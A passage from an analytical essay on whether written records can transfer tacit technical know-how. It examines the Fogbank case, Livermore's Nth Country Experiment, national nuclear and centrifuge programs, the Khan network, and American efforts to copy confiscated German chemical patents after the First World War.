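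The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later examined why this proved so difficult. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reported that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process, that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, and that only a small pilot plant remained.

NNSA recognized the danger and planned three precautions. It would open a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute for Fogbank that was easier to make. The factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. The pilot plant lost its funding for a while to more urgent warhead programs and did less work than planned. NNSA dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, having made it before, and because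 the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. The agency's own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with its final batches. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue but missed its deadline, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which only $22 million went on solving the production problems. Another $23 million paid for developing the substitute after all, and $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited.

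In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for FOGBANK. It said it had met the usual difficulties of starting up a complicated process, although the departure of experienced staff had made the task harder. The Center, an advocacy group, argued that GAO had found terrible management rather than a lack of expertise.

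GAO's timetable supports much of this argument. The factory opened late by almost the same amount of time as the warhead was delayed. NNSA had allowed two years to relearn the process. The factory opened in about the spring of 2006, and by the agency's account it was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, so the relearning seems to have taken about as long as planned.

The batches failed because they lacked an impurity that the finished material needed, not because of poor management. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explains that the original process had supplied the impurity by accident. The new factory started with cleaner ingredients, and no one realized that this removed the source of the impurity. The original makers had not known that their product depended on it.

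In Collins's classification this is unrecognized knowledge, like the short capacitor lead on the laser. Fuller records would have helped with other parts of the process, but neither records nor the retired workers could have supplied an explanation that nobody had. A sample of the original ingredients might have been more useful than either, since it would have contained the source of the impurity whether or not anyone knew what it did.

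Some people cited Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads instead of maintaining old ones. In its note *Curating the Stockpile*, NukeWatch, a group critical of new warheads, replies that NNSA only had to give production some priority. Both sides have a point, since the knowledge really was missing and NNSA recovered it. But NNSA had advantages that a thief would lack, including a pilot plant and old warheads containing the original material. It was also remaking only one ingredient rather than a whole weapon.

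Good records have been more useful elsewhere. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which closed in 1989, made the plutonium cores of American weapons and documented its processes in detail. Los Alamos, which has resumed this work, says those records now help it make better decisions. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?* quotes Livermore's director, Kim Budil, as saying that designers are reading the plant's original build books to find its "secret recipe". These remarks suggest that a detailed record can remain valuable for decades after its authors have gone, though they do not show that the books are enough by themselves.

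Finding the right page in a large archive is also difficult. Los Alamos calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eighty years of its weapons documents. The laboratory has therefore built an AI tool that searches more than two million of them. Before setting it up, staff interviewed weapons experts about the main concepts and how they were connected. Someone who stole the whole archive would have the same search problem but couldn't interview those experts.

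### The Nth Country Experiment

The best American counterevidence comes from Livermore. In the 1960s, officials wanted to know how easily another country could become a nuclear power, and the laboratory ran a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), it was meant to test whether "a few capable physicists" with only unclassified information could produce a credible weapon design.

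Livermore chose three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They began in the university library, where they found much useful material that the American government had released to promote civilian nuclear power. When they wanted to run a test, they gave a written description of it to an intermediary. Anonymous weapons designers calculated what the result would have been and sent it back.

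The three submitted their design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. Before anyone told them whether it was any good, they went on a lecture tour of government agencies and laboratories, where they answered carefully worded questions. After the last lecture, a Livermore weapons designer told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion.

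The three physicists' result is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the interviews. If a newcomer needs five years beside experienced designers to become useful, three newcomers should not have managed a credible design on their own in three years of part-time work. MacKenzie and Spinardi also cite reports that undergraduates, and scientists awaiting security clearances at the weapons laboratories, drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents. The most likely explanation is that the tasks were different. The professional designers were refining compact warheads with small margins, while the three physicists needed only a design that would work.

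The experiment was also easier than a real weapons program in at least two ways. The physicists received test results from experts whose calculations they could trust. Deciding what to ask took considerable skill, but they did not have to build the apparatus, run the test properly or notice when it had gone wrong. Collins's laser builders failed at this kind of work. The physicists also knew that a bomb was possible, which one of them later called their big advantage over the wartime scientists, although any country starting today would know that too.

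The larger limitation is that nobody built the bomb. A paper design can show that the people who produced it understood the principles and that experienced reviewers found no fatal mistake, but not that the same people, or anyone they could hire, could make the parts to the required standard and assemble them. The reviewers' verdict was also a prediction, and the weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had seen many predictions turn out wrong.

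In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, warned that a small group with stolen fissile material could make a crude bomb using readily available knowledge and equipment. He later became more cautious, putting his name to an analysis that still treated this as possible but placed more emphasis on practical skill. According to the analysis, writers had already described the necessary operations in a straightforward way, but the work was most unlikely to go smoothly without someone who had done it before. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of nobody who had tried it.

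Nautilus concludes from the experiment that fissile material, rather than scientific knowledge, limited the spread of the bomb. That may be true, but the experiment did not test it, because it involved neither fissile material nor manufacturing. The experiment does make Oppenheimer's 1942 estimate look more plausible. About half a dozen physicists may have been enough for the theory of a simple bomb, and the rest of the 3,000 people at Los Alamos were there largely for work that the three at Livermore never had to do.

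## Countries that worked from foreign nuclear designs

National weapons programs had to do the manufacturing and testing that the Nth Country Experiment left out. Several started from another country's design, some with only a spy's written description and others with colleagues who had worked at Los Alamos. If unwritten skill matters as much as the American designers believed, the programs with Los Alamos veterans should have done better than those with only documents.

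Most of the dates below come from *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. The starting dates are approximate, since a program rarely begins on a particular day.

| Country | What it obtained | Start | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No earlier bomb to copy | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | A spy's diagram and description of an American bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
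| Britain | Former Los Alamos staff and a manual they wrote from memory | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | No known design, but some experience of producing fissile material | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | Soviet training and a reactor, but little about weapons | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 |
| Pakistan | Stolen centrifuge drawings and, reportedly, a tested Chinese bomb design | About 1974 | 1998 | Not comparable |
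| Iraq | Equipment, publications and computer programs from many countries | Mid-1970s | None | Unfinished in 1991 |
| Libya | Centrifuge equipment and drawings | Uncertain | None | Never finished |

These figures seem to count against the view that tacit knowledge is decisive, although the countries also differed greatly in money, urgency and industry. The Soviet Union had only documents, yet it finished a year faster than Britain, which had experienced designers. France had neither a design nor designers and took as long as Britain.

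### What the Soviet Union did with stolen documents

The Soviet program comes closest to a test of documents alone. No Soviet scientist had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, and nobody from the project joined the Soviet effort. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission at Los Alamos, had helped design the plutonium bomb and gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a fairly detailed description of it. These papers reached Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, and a few trusted colleagues in the second half of 1945. Khariton's group was already working on its own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer.

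The Soviet copy took slightly longer to build than the American original, although Stalin gave it enormous priority. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first Soviet weapons laboratory and had to explain why he wanted so many. He eventually needed many times that number. The nuclear experiments were demanding and dangerous, but engineering seems to have caused more trouble, because the scientists had little experience of mass production. In 1948 General Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, became Khariton's deputy and took charge of the engineering. The finished bomb differed from the American one only in minor ways.

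Khariton later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", because Soviet scientists and engineers had to do all the same calculations and experiments. His statement deserves a lot of weight because he had built a bomb from stolen papers, but he also had a reason to want his colleagues, rather than a spy, to get the credit. In addition, a team that suspected a planted error, or feared what Stalin would do after a failure, would have wanted to check every figure however complete the documents were. The amount of repeated work is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the documents left out.

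### How much time espionage saved

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet program, seems to have valued the stolen material more highly. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes a letter in which he wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research". It also reports that the historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the program, believes stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates that Fuchs and the other Western scientists who passed on secrets together saved the program about two years.

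These are judgments rather than calculations, since nobody knows when the Soviets would have tested a bomb without spies. Holloway made his before most of the Russian records were available. He told the Nuclear Museum that when his book was nearly finished, he wondered whether to put it aside and wait for new material.

American forecasts offer a rough baseline, because the forecasters did not know how much Fuchs had given away. According to *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an article in Asterisk, one of the lower estimates was that the Soviets would need five years from 1946, or until about 1951. In 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton thought they would need until at least 1952, and said he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. The Soviet test came in 1949, two years earlier than the five-year forecast, which matches the Federation's figure. But the forecasts vary too widely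 for the match to mean much, and the forecasters may have underestimated Soviet science.

Khariton and Kurchatov may both have been right. Knowing which approach works saves a team from trying the others, even if it still has to do all the laboratory work on the one it chooses. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Fuchs's data gave the Soviets the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. The Smyth Report, an official history of the American project published in 1945, had the same effect. The Soviets could concentrate on plutonium, for example, without rushing to enrich uranium at the same time. Because the report was public, espionage doesn't account for all the time saved.

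Such guidance helps only if it is correct, and Fuchs's information about the hydrogen bomb was not. He knew only the ideas that Los Alamos had before he left. According to a memorandum by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at wartime Los Alamos, American scientists had found nearly every important assumption in the early design to be wrong within months of President Truman's decision to develop the weapon (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Bethe concluded that a Soviet program based on what Fuchs knew must have failed in the same way. But he could only guess at what the Soviets had, and Physics Today reports later Russian research showing that Fuchs passed on more than he admitted in his confession. Files from an unfinished project contain its mistakes as well as its discoveries, and a thief may have no quick way to tell them apart.

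### Britain's manual from memory

Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, who worked in many parts of the laboratory. A 1946 American law ended the collaboration, and the British had to leave their written records behind. When Britain began its own bomb project in 1947, former members of the mission helped write a working manual from memory, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the American bomb without repeating all the laborious work. Fuchs was particularly helpful because spying for the Soviets had given him an outstanding memory of what Los Alamos had done. Unlike his colleagues, he had also taken papers with him.

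The British could list the bomb's components and explain its principle very clearly, but their practical knowledge was patchier. Nobody on the mission had seen every part of the work, and knowing what a finished part should be like was not enough to make one. They had to invent many of their own techniques. Some parts never came out exactly the right shape, so the team made up the difference with adhesive tape. In 1944 planners expected the whole atomic research establishment, including its reactor staff, to employ fewer than 400 people. By the start of 1952 it employed more than 5,000 besides its industrial workers, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

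Personal contact may still have been useful. Britain had fewer resources than the United States for making fissile material, and other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff. The team also deliberately departed from the American design, largely for safety. The project's leader, William Penney, thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off carrying a complete weapon, and solving that problem led the team to change the central part of the bomb in 1950 and again in 1951.

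Britain's experience suggests that a couple of dozen insiders help a nuclear program less than one might expect. Benjamin Sims's idea that skill lies in exchanges between people would explain this, since the British had left most of their wartime colleagues behind. A simpler possible explanation is that twenty people had not learned everything that 3,000 knew.

France and China had even less direct help with weapons. The French project employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those producing plutonium, and three times as many two years later. China's program involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants trained to prospect for and refine uranium. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb but never delivered it. The Chinese remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When two of them went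 home in 1960, they left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and use. In both countries, as in the Soviet Union and Britain, most of the reported problems were in engineering rather than nuclear physics.

### Time spent on fissile material

All these programs had to build an industry to make plutonium or enriched uranium, which typically took far more people and money than designing the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit they cannot tell how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. They therefore reject any conclusion that designing a weapon takes a specific number of months or years.

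Design problems did not delay the bomb if the designers solved them before the plutonium was ready. One account of Britain's last year before the test describes "a frantic race against time", with problems in both the weapon's components and the plutonium supply, which suggests that the two were ready at about the same time. Livermore could draw on the American stock of fissile material, but its first designs were so unusual that its experience doesn't settle whether design problems delay a bomb either.

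Pakistan might be a better case for separating the two. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb, reportedly one that China had tested in 1966. An American official compared the gift to a cookbook, which does not guarantee a cake on the first try. Dennis, citing press reports, writes that China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If these accounts are right, Pakistan had both a proven design and material, yet it took several years to master the design, according to a report quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi.

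Dennis concludes that Chinese help did little to speed up Pakistan's development of the bomb. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from officials' remarks and newspaper reports about a secret program. The date of Pakistan's first test, in 1998, is also a poor guide to when it learned to make a weapon.

More is known about Iraq, because international inspectors examined its program closely after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had money, determination and a fairly large technical workforce. Its scientists searched the published literature thoroughly and obtained computer programs relevant to weapons. It also bought specialized equipment from companies in Germany, the United States, Britain, Italy, France, Sweden and Japan. By 1991 the team had produced at least five bomb designs, each better than the last, but no final, practical one. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an assessment that Iraq's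 weak point was a "lack of skilled personnel", and infer that a country cannot simply buy that skill along with the machines.

Other problems also held Iraq back. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium, forcing it to concentrate on enriching uranium, which was more demanding. Foreign governments intercepted some of its purchases. Dennis points out that Iraq tried to enrich uranium with the same kind of machine that Ernest Lawrence had built for the Manhattan Project. Intelligence agencies had misjudged Iraq's skill and assumed it would start from the point other countries had already reached. A "lack of skilled personnel" may also mean that staff had not learned things already in textbooks.

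### Evidence that copying can be easier

MacKenzie and Spinardi point out several facts that count against their own argument. One is that first tests outside the United States apparently succeeded, which would be surprising if the work depended heavily on experience that newcomers lacked. They attribute this success to thorough preparation, which no one skimped on because fissile material was so expensive. On this view, a successful first test reflects years of careful work and does not show that the work was easy.

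Most governments also saw their first device as a step toward a larger and more sophisticated arsenal, and even Iraq's plans struck some observers as "grandiose". A country content with a crude bomb might need less skill. Machines have also replaced some of the skill. The British designers did their calculations on mechanical calculators, but by the mid-1990s anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. Iraq's difficulties suggest that such purchases help a good deal but still leave much for people to learn.

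Most countries also moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. The Americans took seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five and China three. Only France was slower, at eight. The weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed also seemed more confident that written knowledge was enough for this second step. But the later countries knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which American scientists had seriously doubted. Their laboratories had also already built atomic bombs, and that experience may have reduced their need for outside knowledge.

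### Gas centrifuges developed without help

Gas centrifuges more seriously challenge the idea that newcomers need a teacher. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp argues that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He told MIT News that he reached this conclusion by studying the histories of 21 programs and the machine's technical requirements. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He included countries that wanted centrifuges for civilian fuel because he thinks studying only the latest weapons-seekers exaggerates the importance of black markets.

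In a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Henry Sokolski, Kemp counts twenty countries that acquired centrifuges. He says seventeen began with small, simple machines, and fourteen developed them without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins summarizes Kemp's article but gives the last number as thirteen.

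The programs were also small. Kemp calculates that those with known dates took an average of 25 months, plus or minus about 11, to develop a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. American and British teams that started in 1960 had almost no relevant knowledge and never more than 15 technical staff, yet succeeded in about 15 months. The slowest independent program, in Australia, took almost six years, but it began with three people and never had more than six.

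Collins found no laser that anyone had built from written sources alone. If Kemp is right, several countries built centrifuges mainly from published American reports. Better documents may explain part of the contrast. Captured German and Austrian scientists had helped perfect the Soviet centrifuge, and when they were allowed to go home in 1956, they took their knowledge of its principles with them. American officials brought one of them, Gernot Zippe, to Washington in early 1957 to brief them on the machine, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records. The United States then hired him to replicate it, and published the results before trying to make the subject secret. The published work therefore came from someone who had already got the machine working in two countries and who probably knew better than most authors what a newcomer needed to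 know.

This history also means that the American and British teams had more than documents to work from, because the United States had employed Zippe himself and passed the technology to Britain in 1960. Australia is probably a better test. Fifteen people working for 15 months comes to fewer than 20 person-years, while the Australian effort took between 18 and 36. On this very rough comparison, the Australians needed at most about twice the labour without a teacher, though one small program can't show how much extra labour is usual.

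Kemp's evidence is weaker as a guide to how often a new program would succeed. The list of twenty countries in his notes includes Libya, although he says elsewhere in them that its program never succeeded. Secret programs that failed early might also have left no trace, and Kemp points out that intelligence agencies missed even some successful ones for decades. A future government therefore could not count on a success rate of fourteen out of twenty. Kemp also counts a program as successful once it has a machine ready for mass production, which is well short of having a bomb.

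Many of the independent programs were in countries with strong industries, such as Germany, Japan and Sweden. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an official American estimate that non-industrial countries, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and the help of a more advanced country. Kemp replies that tools and published information have improved so much since then that most countries could now manage alone. But according to Jenkins, Kemp accepts that export controls make the task harder by forcing a country to develop the technology and solve the inevitable problems itself.

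Sources disagree about whether the countries that cause the most concern could have built centrifuges without foreign help. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation, holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges themselves and relied on foreign suppliers. Kemp replies that several such countries, including Pakistan and Iran, had their own programs before any help arrived, and that these would almost certainly have succeeded. Because those countries accepted help, nobody can check what would have happened without it.

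### Khan's drawings and Libya's purchases

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole designs and information about suppliers in 1975. He later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Carrigan thinks the spread of such explicit knowledge was extraordinarily helpful to several national programs, but Kemp thinks it probably harmed Pakistan's.

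The drawings Khan stole were for an advanced centrifuge, much harder to make than the machine a country usually builds first. They also lacked the manufacturing specifications that would have hinted at the difficulty. According to Kemp, Pakistan's engineers made so many compromises that their version performed worse than the simpler machines other countries usually developed independently. He bases this on histories of the program and on statements by its former head and its chief scientist, who may not have been neutral about Khan's contribution. If they were right, Khan's mistake was to choose a design suited to an experienced Dutch manufacturer rather than a beginner.

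Kemp contrasts these drawings with the help that South Africa and Iraq received from experienced German engineers. He considers that help technically sound, and says that foreign assistance seemed to bring a useful centrifuge capability closer only in these two countries. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes Iraq's program before much help arrived. The program began in 1987 with an old, inefficient design that had been public for decades, and by early 1988 it was having many problems making parts and running test machines. A German firm then became one of its most important contacts.

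This pattern supports the distinction between documents and people, although Kemp's main argument is that countries can succeed without stolen designs or foreign teachers. The comparison is imperfect because Khan's drawings were incomplete and the Germans supplied better documents as well as advice. Iraq also spent only about a year on the published design before turning to the Germans, which was hardly long enough to show that it could not have succeeded alone.

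Libya had the money to buy equipment but seems to have lacked people who could use it. Khan apparently promised a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have operated it, and notes that Muammar Qaddafi, the Libyan leader, had bought sophisticated Western arms that his forces couldn't use. Even if the system had worked, Libya would have depended on its supplier for the skills to assemble a weapon. Some of the equipment ended up at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *Tracking the technology*, from Nuclear Engineering International, shows President George W. Bush inspecting it there.

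Kemp agrees that Libya's program failed, both before and after Khan's help, but he largely blames the country's institutions, which could not organize stable development work. Dennis emphasizes missing skills, but the two explanations overlap, because a country that cannot keep a team together will struggle to build up practical experience even if it buys more drawings.

### Whether missing know-how stops a program

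Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He argues that a government will be difficult to stop if it has the resources, the time and a civilian nuclear power program and treats the bomb as a priority, but that other countries can use the delay for diplomacy or economic pressure.

The programs that reached a test fit this conclusion, but almost any program that reached a test would. MacKenzie and Spinardi's list of dates covers only programs that people believe succeeded, so it cannot show how many others gave up. Iraq and Libya are more informative, and neither clearly failed for lack of know-how alone. War and international inspections ended Iraq's program, and Libya gave up its own in a settlement that brought relief from sanctions. Without these events, both countries might eventually have succeeded, although Libya had shown little sign of it. Missing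 knowledge that would not stop a program by itself can therefore still help to stop it, because the delay it causes leaves more time for something else to end the program.

The length of the delay is harder to establish. In the Soviet case it was at most four years and probably much less, since the country was building an atomic industry at the same time. For centrifuges, Kemp's figures suggest that a capable team starting from published reports might need one to three years, or longer if it is very small. Some of that time goes to design and testing that even people with the relevant skill would have to do.

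Dennis's conclusion holds only if the country can also learn from its own failures. Kemp similarly identifies running a research and development program as the part that remains hard. The Soviet Union could bring in engineers when its physicists struggled with manufacturing, and Australia kept a handful of people working on the same machine for almost six years. Libya worked undetected for about 16 years, with Khan's help for part of that time, but never developed a successful centrifuge program.

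## Histories of copied industrial technology

Established manufacturers with money and trained staff are a better test of the value of technical drawings than Libya's centrifuge program, which was too disorganized to be a fair one. Manufacturers also don't have to wait for fissile material. American chemical companies had these advantages when they took over German patents after the First World War, but they still struggled for years.

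### German dyes without German chemists

Before World War I, American industry lagged in synthetic organic chemistry, which produced most modern dyes and many drugs. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) reports that German firms received 70% of American patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. The British naval blockade then cut off the supply, and the last shipment of German dyes arrived in March 1915. The price of indigo, 90% of which had come from Germany, rose from 20 cents a pound in 1914 to nearly 70 cents in 1917, giving anyone able to make it a strong incentive to do so.

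In October 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, and a week before the armistice it amended the act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Colors of War* (2026), the official in charge, Mitchell Palmer, also seized the German firm Bayer's factory in Rensselaer, New York. The government took more than 4,500 chemical patents. A new body, the Chemical Foundation, licensed 727 of them to 326 American firms between 1919 and 1926.

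American chemists could already read the confiscated German patents, which were public documents, so the licences gave firms permission to use the inventions but no new information. German companies had often described their inventions badly on purpose, which made the patents poorer guides than the internal files a spy might steal.

The first results were poor. By late 1919 American dye companies could make only about a hundred more dyes than before the war. DuPont's first batches of indigo came out green, even though a British firm that had bought a confiscated German plant had agreed to share its indigo secrets with it. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug from the confiscated patents.

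The Winthrop Chemical Company had Bayer's production machinery and patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. According to an account that Moser and Voena quote, the German supervisors were in jail or had been deported, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. The missing knowledge was unwritten, or at least unavailable. It may still have been possible to write down, since good operating instructions might have prevented the failure.

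DuPont tried to gain the knowledge it lacked by hiring German chemists. In February 1921 the press reported, under the headline *Germans Call for Arrest of Chemists Who Fled to America*, that Germany had issued warrants for four former Bayer experts who had signed contracts with DuPont. Dutch authorities had also seized a trunk of documents and drawings on its way out of Germany. One of the chemists, by then in New York, denied that he or his associates had brought any papers.

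DuPont's reply appeared the next day in *German Dye Tricks Baffle Americans*. The company said that many patent records were incomplete or misleading, that "only a German chemist can put them into practical use", and that it mainly needed people with manufacturing experience. DuPont was defending itself against a charge of buying trade secrets, so it had a reason to say it wanted people who could interpret the patents. If the trunk was meant for DuPont, the company also wanted better documents.

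Some of the experienced people were already in America. Steen's *Confiscated commerce* describes how the German companies' American importers had employed staff skilled in the technical side of the business. When imports collapsed and anti-German feeling rose, many of them found work in the new domestic industry.

Budget cuts also caused some of the delay at DuPont. During the recession of 1920, the company cut its dye research team from 565 people to 217 in about six months. Chemists ended up washing their own dishes, and there were fewer people to do the experiments.

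### Ammonia and the undisclosed catalyst

The German firm BASF opened the first commercial plant for synthetic ammonia, an ingredient of fertilizers and explosives, in 1913. Its method, the Haber-Bosch process, combines nitrogen and hydrogen at about 200 times atmospheric pressure and 500 °C, using a catalyst to speed up the reaction. In its patents, BASF described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but avoided saying what the catalyst was or how to prepare it.

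The American company General Chemical began working on ammonia synthesis after BASF demonstrated its method in New York in 1912. *First Steps* (Travis 2021) describes how the company's staff searched the literature and patent applications, found their own iron catalyst and built a small pilot plant in 1915 and 1916. During the war the government paid for a full-scale plant near Muscle Shoals, Alabama. *Recent Progress in Nitrogen Fixation* (Child 1926) reports that it cost about $13 million and never ran satisfactorily. Officials had so little confidence in the plant that they also built another, using an older method, for $70 million.

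In 1919 American officers visited BASF's works at Oppau, in the French zone of occupation, and probably took samples of the catalyst without permission. The samples went to a new government laboratory in Washington, where the chemist Alfred Larson developed a similar catalyst. Travis believes Larson based it on the German patents and an analysis of the samples, which would have supplied information that the patents concealed.

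Even with the sample and, by Child's account, a staff of about 75, the laboratory took just over five years to solve most of the chemical and technical problems. General Chemical had meanwhile joined with another firm, which received details of the German catalyst from British investigators who had also been to Oppau. Their plant at Syracuse, New York, started up in August 1921. Its ammonia was too impure for refrigeration, then the main American market for ammonia, until the company added distillation equipment.

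Moser and Voena cite an estimate that American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate BASF's process, which fits the nine years between the New York demonstration and the start of production at Syracuse. Missing know-how only partly explains the delay. General Chemical had to find a steel that could withstand the pressure, which was a problem of materials as well as skill. The United States also needed synthetic ammonia less than Germany did, because it could import nitrate from Chile and recover ammonia from coke ovens. Travis thinks this reduced the incentive to build. No American plant was large enough to compete in the fertilizer market until 1928.

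Buying the equipment was faster than starting from patents. The Italian inventor Luigi Casale had developed a rival process that used much higher pressures, and in 1923 he set up a company at Niagara Falls with converters and compressors shipped from Italy. The company was still ordering electrical equipment that November, but it was producing ammonia by the following July. It had the same trouble with impurities as Syracuse, even with an Italian representative on hand. Because Casale had already done the development work, the company had much less to learn, and it could run the process without being able to invent a new one. DuPont later acquired the American rights to Casale's process after aggressive litigation.

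The government laboratory made its results freely available from 1924, but its staff still supervised the construction of the first commercial plant to use its design, in Seattle. Many of its chemists later worked in the industry, and Larson joined DuPont.

By then, licences under the German patents served partly as legal protection, so a firm might want one without intending to copy the process. Ernst (1928), in *Fixation of Atmospheric Nitrogen*, understood that all American producers using direct synthesis had licences under the original Haber patents. The directors of Casale's Niagara company approved taking a German licence purely as a defence, in case someone challenged their own patents in court.

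### Whether the licences led to new inventions

A company that can reproduce a dye may still be unable to invent a better one. Moser and Voena looked at this second ability by counting patents granted to American inventors before and after the confiscation. The patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses, and American firms had received at least one German licence in 336 of the 7,248 chemical subclasses in the study. The authors compared the change in these subclasses with the change in the others:

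gain = (L after − L before) − (U after − U before)

L is the average number of American patents a year in a subclass with a licence, and U is the average in a subclass without one. Subtracting the change in U from the change in L removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as better chemical education or a general tariff. The full calculation also allows for foreign patents and lasting differences between subclasses.

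In the basic estimate, the licensed subclasses gained about 0.15 American patents a year, an increase of nearly a quarter over the average of 0.62. The paper's summary figure is 20%. French inventors, who could not obtain the licences, showed no similar gain. Counting only each patent's primary subclass reduces the gain from having a licence to 8%, which is not clearly different from zero, although each additional licence still has a measurable effect.

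The gain took a long time to appear. It was strongest for patents granted after 1931. Approval took two or three years, so inventors had applied for these patents from about 1928, six to nine years after most of the licences. Moser and Voena think that firms first had to learn to make the German products, which fits the green indigo and the idle machines at Winthrop. But firms also needed time to build factories, and the patent figures can't distinguish that delay from the time spent learning.

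DuPont's patents offer some evidence that firms learn by making things. Its patenting rose about four times as much in subclasses where it held a licence as in subclasses where only other firms held one. But DuPont chose its licences, and may have chosen subjects where it already expected to make progress.

The 20% figure is a poor estimate of what a thief would gain, because a licence let an American firm build a factory without fear of a lawsuit, and a foreign government using stolen files doesn't need that permission. American firms also had help from protective tariffs, government market information and university research, which Steen's *The American Synthetic Organic Chemicals Industry* lists among the things that built the industry. The study suggests that copying can lead to original work, but only after the copier has spent years making the product.

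### The surveys of occupied Germany

Because the Allies occupied Germany after the Second World War, they could get much more than patents. Their investigators could enter factories, question staff and copy internal records. Physics Today's *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, a review of a book by the historian Douglas O'Reagan, describes hundreds of military and civilian technicians searching universities and industrial plants in the American zone. They reportedly sent home 55 tons of documents, blueprints and patents, and tens of thousands of reports on the sites they visited.

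Microfilm had made it practical to copy documents on a large scale. In his dissertation, *Science, Technology, and Know-How*, O'Reagan (2014) finds that officials in the United States, Britain and France disagreed about whether copied documents could transfer a technology or whether people had to learn much of it through hands-on experiment and training. He argues that these differing beliefs led the three governments to adopt different policies.

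According to a summary of O'Reagan's findings by CHSTM, a consortium for the history of science, the Americans and British eventually realized that their extensive notes and detailed reports often lacked the know-how that comes from training on the job or in the laboratory. The French seem to have been more aware of this problem from the start. They preferred closer contact with German scientists, partly to learn from them and partly to keep them under observation in case Germany tried to rearm.

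People who had visited the factories wrote the reports, but a manufacturer reading one on microfilm could not go back and ask about what the investigator had missed. The investigator might not have known what was missing either, as was the case for the Glasgow physicists after their week in Moscow. Recruited staff can stay until the copy works, as the captured scientists who worked on the Soviet centrifuge did.

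The American reports may also have disappointed their readers because German industry was less advanced than the Americans expected. In that case, some reports would have been of little use however much know-how they contained. Germany had a great scientific reputation, and its scientists had won more Nobel Prizes than those of any other country, but O'Reagan calls his chapter on the American program a study of the "myth of German technological superiority". Many of the agencies involved also duplicated one another's work or did not know what the others were doing.

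The history is therefore better evidence of what officials came to believe about know-how than of how much the microfilm left out. That belief had lasting effects on business and law, and companies began to pay more attention to know-how as something separate from patents. The idea was much older. O'Reagan notes that the earliest British patents, in the fifteenth century, were meant to attract foreign craftsmen who would teach apprentices in Britain. In a later essay, O'Reagan argues that countries exchange technical know-how by exchanging scientists and students, and that restricting visas is the wrong lesson to take from this history.

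### The Soviet copy of the B-29

Soviet engineers had examples of the B-29, the American bomber that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, but no access to the factories that made it. A damaged B-29 landed at Vladivostok in July 1944 after a raid on Manchuria, and three more soon came down in Soviet territory, one in a crash. The Soviet Union released the crews but kept the planes.

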